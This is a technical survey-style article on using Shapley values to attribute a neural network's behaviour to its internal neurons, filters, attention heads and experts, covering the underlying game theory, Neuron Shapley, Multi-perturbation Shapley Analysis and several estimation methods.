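# Shapley-value attribution of neural network internal dimensions and features

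## Background: activations, ablation and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Researchers apply it to neural networks by treating internal parts, such as neurons, as the players. The payoff is a measure of the network's behavior, such as its accuracy on a test set or the score it gives to one answer. Each part receives a number, and the numbers add up to what the parts produce together.

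### Inside a trained network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that a part of the network produces on a given input, so it varies with the input. Each single number that comes out of the non-linear function is a neuron. In image networks, researchers usually study filters, each of which applies one small set of weights at every location in the image. At the end, the network produces logits, one raw score for each possible answer, and a last step converts these into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding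 the same number to every logit changes nothing.

Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model begins with one vector for each token, its embedding. The layers then update the vector at every position by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contributes in two steps. Its attention heads, working in parallel, bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons, then processes each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the algebra in full. In slightly simplified notation, the stream at one position after $L$ layers of $H$ heads each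 is

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h} + m^{l}\right)$$

where $x^{0}$ is the embedding, $a^{l,h}$ is the vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ adds, and $m^{l}$ is the vector that the layer's MLP adds. The MLP's vector is itself a sum, in which every neuron contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. One can therefore break the final stream down into the embedding, the heads and the single neurons with nothing left over. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

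The formula leaves out normalization. Modern transformers rescale the stream before it enters each block of heads and each MLP. The common version, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. In both versions, the divisor depends on everything in the stream. For example, suppose a stream with two entries is the sum of one head's output, (3, 0), and another's, (0, 4). The root mean square of (3, 4) is about 3.54, so the next block receives roughly (0.85, 1.13). Without the second head, the stream is (3, 0), its root mean square is 2.12, and the next block receives (1.41, 0). Removing the second head therefore increases the first head's contribution to the next block's input by two thirds, even though the first head's output hasn't changed. Analysts often hold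 the divisor constant, which restores the simple sum but ignores this effect.

The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns more broadly that adding a vector $v$ at a middle layer does not simply add $v$ to the final stream, even though the stream at a late layer is exactly the sum of the earlier outputs. Every later head and MLP receives a changed input and responds to it non-linearly. The sum therefore gives exactly what each part added on one run, but finding out what the network would have done without that part requires running the network again.

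### Neurons, coordinates, directions and features

Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" in a strict sense, for the direct output of a non-linear function that acts on one number at a time. A coordinate, or dimension, is one entry of any activation vector in the basis of the stored weights. Entry 200 of the residual stream is a coordinate but not a neuron, because it isn't the direct output of such a function.

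A direction is any vector of length one in the space of activations, whether or not it lies along a coordinate axis. The amount of a direction that an activation contains is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Both coordinates of the activation (3, 4) are well away from zero, but the activation lies entirely along the direction (0.6, 0.8). It contains 5 of that direction and 0 of the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

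"Feature" is the least precisely defined of the four terms. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the field has no agreed definition, though most authors mean a property of the input that a person can recognize, such as the positive or negative tone of a sentence. Many researchers hypothesize that networks represent features as directions, or as small sets of directions. A researcher can look for these directions by training a classifier to separate positive from negative sentences by their activations, or by training a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A learned feature is a direction found by such a procedure, and it may not match a property that people recognize.

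These distinctions matter partly because not every neuron stands for one feature. An MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a special status (a privileged basis) and encourages features to line up with them. The residual stream has no such function acting on it, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that one could rotate it, along with the matrices around it, without changing the model's behavior. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a convenient ideal in which each neuron of an image classifier would fire only for one visual feature, such as the color red or a left-facing curve, but trained networks often depart from this ideal. "Unit" is the neutral word for anything that can receive a score, whether a neuron, a filter, an attention head, a coordinate or a learned feature.

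### Attribution and ablation

Attribution gives each part of a system a score for its share in an outcome. Input attribution scores the words of a prompt or the pixels of a picture, and internal attribution scores units inside the network. Because the residual stream is additive, multiplying the output of a head or an MLP by the final weight matrix shows how much that output adds directly to the logit of a given token. This score, which Ferrando and colleagues call direct logit attribution, takes little compute but misses the unit's effect through later layers, which can be most of its total effect in a deep model.

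Ablation captures both routes. The experimenter runs the network, replaces one unit's activation with another value, lets the later layers recompute with the same weights, and records how the result changes. The replacement value, called the baseline, can be zero, an average or an activation from another input. Ferrando and colleagues prefer the word "intervention" because ablation doesn't actually remove anything from the network.

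The simplest experiment ablates one unit, leaves the others intact, and measures the change in the payoff, called the unit's leave-one-out effect. A large part of the method's appeal is that scoring every unit in a 1,000-unit network takes only 1,001 measurements. Its weakness is that each unit is tested only with all the others intact. Early work on transformers found that removing even a sizable fraction of the attention heads might do little harm to performance. A head with a small leave-one-out effect may do nothing, or some other head may do the same thing.

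### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with this by testing each unit in every possible company. The setting is a set $N$ of $n$ players and a payoff function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, that is, to every subset of the players. In a network, $S$ is the set of units left intact while the experimenter ablates the rest. The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition is the amount by which the payoff changes when $i$ joins. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these amounts over all coalitions that do not contain $i$:

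$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the players entering a room one at a time, in random order, each receiving whatever the payoff gains on their arrival. The players in $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ different orders, and the remaining players can arrive after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. The fraction is then just the share of all $n!$ orders in which $i$ finds exactly the members of $S$ already in the room. An equivalent formula averages over the orders directly:

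$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ runs through all orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in order $\pi$.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through an example with three players. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. One can read the players as three neurons and the payoff as percentage points of accuracy above chance. The six orders give these marginal contributions, with the leave-one-out effects added for comparison:

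| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| Shapley value (average) | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 | 25 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

Both methods rank the players the same way here, but the leave-one-out effects add up to only 13 of the 25 points. This is because the players partly duplicate one another, so removing one has little effect while the other two remain.

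What singles out the Shapley value among all possible ways of dividing a payoff is a set of four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all players add up to the payoff of the full set, $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same score.
- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff of any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if one payoff is the sum of two others, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores for the two.

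Lloyd Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms, although researchers disagree about how much these axioms matter for neural networks. He originally listed only three, because his efficiency axiom implied the null-player axiom. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, the original efficiency axiom required that the scores of any group whose members alone determine the payoff add up to the whole payoff. Adding an idle player to such a group leaves this total unchanged, so that player must receive zero, as the null-player axiom requires.

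The textbook definition assumes that an empty coalition has zero value. A network with every unit ablated may still give correct outputs some of the time, so in practice the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the intact network's value and the fully ablated one's.

### Two neurons, three games

Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and gives the right answer (payoff 1) only if both are intact. If A is added first, it contributes 0 and B contributes 1. If B is added first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each neuron a Shapley value of 1/2. Each neuron's leave-one-out effect is 1, because removing either one makes the network lose the right answer. These effects sum to 2, although the total payoff is only 1.

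Now suppose that either neuron is enough. Whichever arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/2. The leave-one-out effect of each is 0. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the answer. *TracLLM* (2025), whose theory concerns passages of input text, calls the situation a unanimity game when the output needs every relevant passage and an existence game when any one of them is enough.

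Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, mention a stranger pair, two neurons that help when both are present or both absent and do harm when only one is there. Setting the payoff to 1 for both or neither and to 0 for one alone completes the comparison:

| Game | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
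| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With two neurons as players, a neuron's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to a network with neither neuron and what it adds to a network that already has the other. A leave-one-out test measures only the second. The argument for Shapley values is that they give redundant units credit and split credit among units that depend on each other, instead of giving each unit all of it.

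In the first two games in the table, A and B each score 1/2, although they are partners in one game and substitutes in the other. Anyone deciding which neuron to remove from a network would need to know which case applies, and the score alone is not enough to tell. Null players always score zero, but neurons that affect the output can also score zero, as both do in the third game, because their positive and negative contributions cancel.

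### From games to networks

Shapley published his value in 1953 for games in which the members of a coalition could divide a payoff of money or utility as they agreed. According to *Lloyd Shapley* (Roth, 2016), the value was meant to summarize how valuable it is to play a game from each position. A year later Shapley and Martin Shubik applied it to voting, where a coalition either wins or loses and a member's power depends on how often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The games in which both neurons are needed, or either suffices, have this form.

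The Shapley value became popular in machine learning as a way to score inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). In SHAP, the players are the inputs to a model and the payoff is a single prediction. A coalition is a set of inputs whose values are known, and its payoff is the model's average prediction given those values. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so an input with weight 2, value 5 and average 3 scores 4. SHAP builds on three earlier Shapley methods, one of which retrained the model on every subset of the inputs. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing attribution methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. They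 also offered faster ways to estimate the scores.

Attribution to internal parts rather than inputs has an earlier precedent in biology, where experiments usually knock out one gene or damage one region at a time. In 2005, *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treated experiments that disturb several elements at once as a cooperative game, with the intact elements as the coalition and the system's performance as the payoff. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, then used Shapley values from multiple knockouts to measure how misleading single knockouts are when genes interact or back each other up. In 2022, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* extended this line of work to an artificial network, scoring all its neurons and connections.

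Ghorbani and Zou extended the Shapley value to the internal units of large networks. Their players were all 17,216 filters that come before the logits in the image classifier Inception-v3, and the payoff was the classifier's accuracy. They chose filters from the whole network because applying an input method to one layer's neurons, as if they were inputs, would ignore interactions with neurons in other layers. They kept the weights fixed, since even a little retraining for each coalition would have required too much computation. The players form $2^{17216}$ coalitions, too many for exact calculation, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the scores from a random sample of player orderings, as nearly everyone has done since.

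More recent work applies Shapley values to transformers. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates them for all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 school mathematics problems, and finds the highest scores in layers 8 to 16 of 22. The estimate considers heads only in pairs, so it could miss effects that need three or more heads at once. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) calculates Shapley values within a single head. Its three players are the head's query and key channels, which determine which parts of the text the head draws on, and its value channel, which determines what the head passes on. With three players, the calculation is exact.

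To apply the Shapley value inside a network, the researcher has to define the game, whereas in a business partnership or a committee the players and payoffs are already given. Every internal attribution therefore depends on four choices: what counts as a player, which payoff to divide, what replaces a removed unit, and which coordinates describe the activations. A head can count as one player or three. The payoff can be accuracy over a whole test set or the logit of one word. A neuron may appear useless when its activation is replaced with zero but important when it is replaced with its average. The activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) when written along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so one player holds the whole activation instead of two sharing it.

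## Players and payoffs: turning a network into a cooperative game

To turn a network into a game, the researcher chooses a list $N$ of $n$ units and a payoff. $V(S)$ is the payoff when the units in $S$ are intact and the other listed units are ablated. Unlisted units are never ablated, so if the list covers only one layer, the "empty" coalition is a network that still has every other layer intact.

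### One input or a whole dataset

The payoff can come from a single input, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" after one prompt, or from a dataset, such as the share of 25,000 images that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is the average of single-image payoffs, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so by the additivity axiom a unit's score for the dataset is the average of its scores for the single images. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that hospitals that cannot share patient data could each score a model's units on their own patients and share only the scores. Opposite effects cancel in the average, so a filter that scores 0.2 on half of the images and −0.2 on the other half scores zero for the dataset. Scores can't be averaged this way when the payoff isn't a sum or average, such as the accuracy for whichever group of people the model serves worst.

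The same units can rank very differently under different payoffs. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of Inception-v3 twice, first with accuracy as the payoff and then with an attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. The attacker made tiny changes to each image so that the network would give a randomly chosen wrong label. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.3.

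Some payoffs don't measure performance. In *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy*, the payoff of a set of attention heads is an entropy that measures how much the earlier tokens they attend to most vary. Calculating these scores involves no ablation, so a high score means that a head's attention varies a lot but doesn't show whether the model needs that head.

### One layer or the whole network

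*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) defines a separate game for each layer, because the aim is to delete that layer's least useful filters. In its example of a layer with three units, the network's accuracy is 90% with all three intact and 10% with the whole layer removed. The first unit adds 45, 45, 15, 35, 5 and 5 percentage points in the six possible orders of adding the units, so its score is the average, 25. The second unit also scores 25, which leaves about 30 points of the 80-point difference for the third.

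A small example shows why Ghorbani and Zou put the filters of all layers into one game instead. Suppose filter A in layer 2 and filter B in layer 5 detect the same thing, and either is enough for the right answer. In a game confined to layer 2, B is always intact, so A never changes the payoff and scores 0. B scores 0 in layer 5's game for the same reason. Like the leave-one-out test, the one-layer games give these filters no credit because each can replace the other. In a joint game, each scores 1/2.

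If the network needs both filters, scoring each layer separately gives them too much credit instead. Each filter gets the full point in its own layer's game, although together they produce only one point. Scores from separate layers are not shares of a common total, so ranking them against one another makes little sense. This matters less to someone who plans to delete a fixed proportion of every layer. Small layers also have few enough coalitions to measure them all. A layer of 10 filters, for example, has only 1,024.

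### How finely to divide the network

The scores also depend on how large the players are. In the game where the network needs both A and B, each scores 1/2. If we instead count B as two players, B1 and B2, and B needs both to function, A's score falls to 1/3 and B1 and B2 together receive 2/3, even though the network is the same.

The reason lies in the proof that the Shapley value is unique, which Ghorbani and Zou restate for networks. Consider a game that pays 1 if every member of a group $R$ is intact and 0 otherwise. The axioms force an equal split, $1/|R|$ for each member and nothing for anyone else. Every payoff function is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity gives

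$$\phi_i=\sum_{R\ni i}\frac{c_R}{|R|},\qquad c_R=\sum_{T\subseteq R}(-1)^{|R|-|T|}\,V(T)$$

The coefficient $c_R$ is what the group $R$ produces beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. In the three-player example from the background section, the players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone and 25 together. The coefficient is −2 for players 2 and 3, −5 for the full trio, and 0 for the other two pairs. Player 2 therefore receives 11 − 2/2 − 5/3 ≈ 8.33, as before. The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the players that take part in it, so counting one unit as two players changes the split.

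The change has no fixed direction. In the following table, "half" means B1 or B2.

| What the network needs | A's score, B whole | A's score, B split |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; B needs both halves | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A and B; either half of B is enough | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A or B; B needs both halves | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A or B; either half of B is enough | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If whole attention heads and single neurons are players in the same game, their scores will partly reflect their difference in size. No general correction is available, because the right one depends on how the parts of each head work together.

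The formula also shows that the pairs-only estimate in the entropy study of attention heads can be inaccurate. In the three-player example, that estimate, $\phi_i \approx c_{\{i\}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j} c_{\{i,j\}}$, gives 7, 10 and 13, which add up to 30 instead of 25.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 and found that accuracy depends heavily on a few of them. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

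Removing 20 random filters out of 17,216 is a weak control, so the comparisons with other rankings are stronger evidence. For four image classes, Ghorbani and Zou defined the payoff as the share of a class's images that the network recognizes. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley scores damaged recognition more than removing those with the largest weights, the strongest responses or the largest leave-one-out effects. They also compared the Shapley ranking with one based on neuron conductance, a gradient-based score. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 filters left accuracy at 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with the conductance ranking. On the overall task, similar damage required removing twice as many filters from the conductance ranking.

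Negative scores were useful too. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to recognize gender from faces, and it correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women in a balanced test set. Removing the filters with the most negative scores for accuracy on Black women's faces raised this figure to 81.9% and overall accuracy on the set from 84.9% to 91.7%. They used half of the images to calculate the scores and the other half to test the result.

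In the attack experiment, removing 16 filters cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. But the network was still vulnerable to a new attacker who knew which filters were missing, and the success rate of attacks designed on other networks fell by only 37% on average.

The concentration in a few filters might come from how Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet were trained, since neither used dropout in its filter layers. Dropout switches off random units during training, which encourages redundancy. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet that dropped each filter half of the time. Its scores were closer to zero, and it still worked after almost half of its filters, the lowest-scoring ones, were removed, but removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still ruined its performance.

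### Multi-perturbation Shapley Analysis

Research on brain damage uses games similar to the biologists' games with multiple knockouts. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, the players are brain regions, and a stroke determines which of them stay intact. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* used 11 bundles of nerve fibers as players and combined everything else into a twelfth, the "rest of the brain". Clinicians can't choose the coalitions, and each patient supplies only one. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* had 272 patients for 150 regions and tracts, which have $2^{150}$ possible combinations, so its method had to estimate the results for the missing ones.

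In an artificial network, researchers can test any coalition. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, turned Multi-perturbation Shapley Analysis into a general software package. Its main addition is the Shapley Mode, a score with the same shape as the network's output. For a network that generates faces, each filter's mode is a set of images that show how much the filter adds to every color value of every pixel. This amounts to a separate game for each value, but all the games use the same runs of the network. The modes of all filters add up to the difference between the normal images and those the network produces with every filter off.

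Dixit and colleagues applied this to 1,987 filters and 32 generated faces. They grouped filters with similar modes and removed whole groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned open smiles into closed-lip smiles that still looked natural. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth left a dark patch around the eyes.

Their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tested how evenly neurons contribute to a network's performance. They trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons, some without regularization and some with a penalty on the weights' absolute size (L1) or their squares (L2). With regularization, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without regularization, removing the top 40 left accuracy at about 50%, and removing the other 160 lowered it slightly.

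To put a number on this spread, they squared each neuron's score $c_i$, divided by the sum of the squares to get proportions $p_i$, and calculated

$$D=\frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log n}$$

$D$ is 1 when all neurons contribute equally and 0 when only one contributes. If two out of four neurons contribute equally and the other two contribute nothing, it is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues found lower values in regularized networks at every size they tried. They also compared each neuron's score with the average size of its weights, which many pruning methods use as a sign of importance. In unregularized networks of up to 50 neurons, the correlation was close to zero. With L1 regularization, it was high at every size.

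The largest test used Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight language model. Each of its 32 layers has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to two of them. The players were all 256 experts, and the payoffs were performance at arithmetic, identifying five languages and naming capital cities. Experts in the first six layers had similar scores across all tasks, while later ones were more specialized. Removing one expert in the second layer caused a 16% drop from the model's average accuracy of 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven in that layer had no significant effect.

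Dixit and colleagues then took the scores from arithmetic and tested them on a different task, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, on which the intact model was right about 65% of the time:

| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring one | Slight increase |
| The 5 lowest | Falls by 4% |
| The 70 lowest | Falls by 14% |
| One high-scoring expert | Falls about as much as without the 70 lowest |
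| The 40 highest | Falls to zero |

This is good evidence that the ranking carries over from sums to word problems. The result for the lowest-ranked experts is harder to interpret because Dixit and colleagues compared only the two ends of the ranking. Removing 70 random experts would have shown how much of the model's resilience comes from a good choice of experts and how much from general redundancy.

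### Sampling orderings

The standard way to estimate Shapley values in large games is to sample orderings, a method that Rozemberczki and colleagues trace to a 2009 paper by Castro and others. The researcher draws a random order of the units and, starting from the intact network, ablates them one by one in that order, measuring the payoff after each step. The drop in payoff when a unit is ablated is one sample of its marginal contribution, and the average of its drops over many orders estimates its Shapley value.

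One ordering of $n$ units takes $n$ evaluations, plus one for the intact network, and gives one sample of each unit's contribution. The estimates are right on average, and their total is exact even after one ordering. Halving the error in the individual estimates takes four times as many orderings.

Early truncation, one of two shortcuts Ghorbani and Zou added, stops an ordering once accuracy falls below a threshold and records a contribution of zero for every unit not yet ablated. Inception-v3's accuracy collapses after it loses about 10% of its filters, so truncation saves over 90% of the computation. It also affects what the score measures, because most of the samples in a filter's average are now zeros by assumption, and the rest come from networks that have lost at most about a tenth of their filters. Assuming zeros is reasonable for accuracy, which has little further to fall, but would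 be risky for a logit, which can keep changing long after the network's answers have become useless.

The other shortcut is a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that allocates a limited number of trials. It suits researchers who want to know which 100 filters matter most and don't need precise scores for the rest. After each round, the algorithm calculates a range that very probably contains each filter's true score. A filter is in the top 100 if its whole range is above the current 100th-highest score, and out if its whole range is below it. The algorithm then samples only the undecided filters and stops when none are left.

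For a filter with $t$ samples, whose variance is $\hat\sigma^2$, the range extends on either side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error and $R$ is the widest possible spread of a marginal contribution, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. With $\delta=0.05$, the second term alone needs about 86,000 samples to shrink to their tolerance of 0.0001, even for a filter that never does anything. This fits what they observed on SqueezeNet, where plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit needed only 8.7% as many on average, because most filters are far enough from the cut-off for a rough estimate to settle the matter. Its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling.

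### What a full run costs

For Inception-v3, one complete ordering takes about 17,200 evaluations. Each evaluation runs a batch of 128 images through the network, so an ordering requires 2.2 million image passes. Ghorbani and Zou ran 3,000 orderings, which without truncation would have required 52 million evaluations, or 6.6 billion image passes. With truncation, most orderings stopped before 1,500 filters, which reduces the total to at most about 4.5 million evaluations, or 576 million image passes. The paper reports $4.5\times10^7$ forward passes, which is ten times the product of its own factors. The run took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

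Mixtral has far fewer players, but each evaluation takes a lot of computation. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orderings of the 256 experts, which gave about 256,000 coalitions. Evaluating them took just under nine days on one A100 data-center graphics processor, even after they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each.

### Regression on sampled coalitions

In an ordering, each measurement contributes to the scores of only two units, the one just ablated and the next. Regression uses every measured coalition for all units at once. It looks for the scores that best predict the payoff of a coalition as a simple sum:

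$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n} w_{|S|}\Bigl(V(S)-V(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad w_s=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

with the condition that the scores add up to $V(N)-V(\emptyset)$. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. In 1988, Charnes and colleagues proved that the solution over all coalitions is exactly the Shapley value, even when the payoff is nothing like a simple sum. In practice, researchers fit the formula to a sample of coalitions, as Lundberg and Lee did in their KernelSHAP method.

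With three players, all six coalitions of one or two players have the same weight. Each player's score is then the average of its value alone and its leave-one-out effect, plus an equal share of the difference between the total and the sum of these averages. In the running example, the averages are 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5, which add up to 22.5, or 2.5 less than the total. Adding a third of that difference, 0.83, to each average gives the earlier scores of 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33.

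Adamczewski and colleagues used 1,000 to 5,000 coalitions per layer for regression, and 5 to 10 orderings for the sampling method. For a layer of 512 filters, 5 to 10 orderings come to roughly 2,600 to 5,100 evaluations, so the costs are similar. To see how well so few samples work, they took two small layers of the digit classifier LeNet-5 and searched for the best set of filters to keep, for each set size from one to five. They then measured how far the top of each ranking overlapped with these sets:

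| Ranking method | Layer of 10 filters | Layer of 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.702 | 0.332 |
| Regression | 0.678 | 0.398 |
| Sampled orderings | 0.676 | 0.452 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.688 | not calculated |
| Best possible ranking | 0.874 | 0.600 |

The leave-one-out test, which takes little compute, did slightly better than even the exact Shapley value in the smaller layer but clearly worse than both estimates in the larger one. Adamczewski and colleagues suspect that larger layers have more redundancy, which would fit the argument for Shapley values, but two layers of one small network are weak evidence for a trend.

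### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. If there are 100 units, the single coalition that contains all the other 99 counts as much as all coalitions of 50 put together. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight instead:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl(V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\bigr)$$

With two players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical. In the three-player example, the Banzhaf values are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which add up to 26.25 rather than the total payoff of 25, so the Banzhaf value violates the efficiency axiom. It is also more sensitive to splitting. If a network needs all of $n$ units, each has a Shapley value of $1/n$ but a Banzhaf value of $1/2^{n-1}$.

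The Banzhaf value is easy to estimate. The researcher includes each unit in a coalition with probability 1/2, measures the payoff, and repeats. A unit's score is the average payoff of the coalitions that contain it minus the average payoff of those that don't. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced this technique, called maximum sample reuse, to score training examples rather than network units. Every measurement contributes to every unit's score, so the technique needs fewer samples than estimating each score separately, by a factor of $n$, the number of units.

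The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, which is a serious drawback for large networks. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, and nearly all subsets of them contain within about 200 of half the total. The network stops working after losing a tenth of its filters at random, so a Banzhaf score for its accuracy would almost always compare two broken networks. The Shapley value partly avoids this because about a tenth of its weight goes to networks that keep at least 90% of their filters.

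### Proxy models

The most accurate recent estimators measure a sample of coalitions, then train a simpler proxy model to predict the payoff from the list of intact units. They calculate the proxy's Shapley values exactly, which is fast if the proxy is a model such as a set of decision trees. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used trees in *ProxySPEX* because they found that when several inputs of a language model interact strongly, smaller groups of those inputs usually do too, and trees learn such nested patterns well. In one case study, the players were attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the task was a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions also let Butler and colleagues remove more heads than they could with a model that gave each head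 a single independent weight.

Errors in a proxy's predicted payoffs carry over into its Shapley scores. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) corrects for this by using maximum sample reuse to estimate the Shapley values of the errors (true payoffs minus predicted payoffs) and adding them to the proxy's scores. The errors are much smaller than the payoffs, so sampling noise affects the estimates less.

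Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found another way to reduce computation. They split the payoff into an odd part, $\tfrac12(V(S)-V(N\setminus S))$, and an even part, $\tfrac12(V(S)+V(N\setminus S))$, and proved that the even part has no effect on Shapley values. In the two-neuron game where the network works only with both neurons or neither, a coalition and its complement always have the same payoff, so the odd part is zero and both neurons score zero. The game where both neurons are needed and the game where either suffices have the same odd part. They therefore give the same Shapley values, which don't show whether the neurons are partners or substitutes. The paper's method, OddSHAP, evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement and fits only the odd part.

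Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight games, using roughly 100 evaluations per player. The table below shows, for four of the games, how many times smaller the squared error was than with sampled orderings. LeverageSHAP is an improved form of the regression method, and RegressionMSR is the proxy method with correction.

| Estimator | Language model, 14 players | Image model, 16 players | Tree model, 79 players | Tree model, 101 players |
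|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| RegressionMSR | 20 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 9 | 60 | 21 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight games, but RegressionMSR was slightly ahead on the only two that involved neural networks. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on 54 datasets and found that the correction reliably helps when scoring single players. When scoring interactions within groups, the correction adds noise that grows quickly with the number of players and the size of the group. They recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, unless the number of evaluations is very large.

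In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a proxy reached an error of 0.010 after 512 evaluations, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP. But those games had only ten players, so 512 evaluations covered half of all coalitions.

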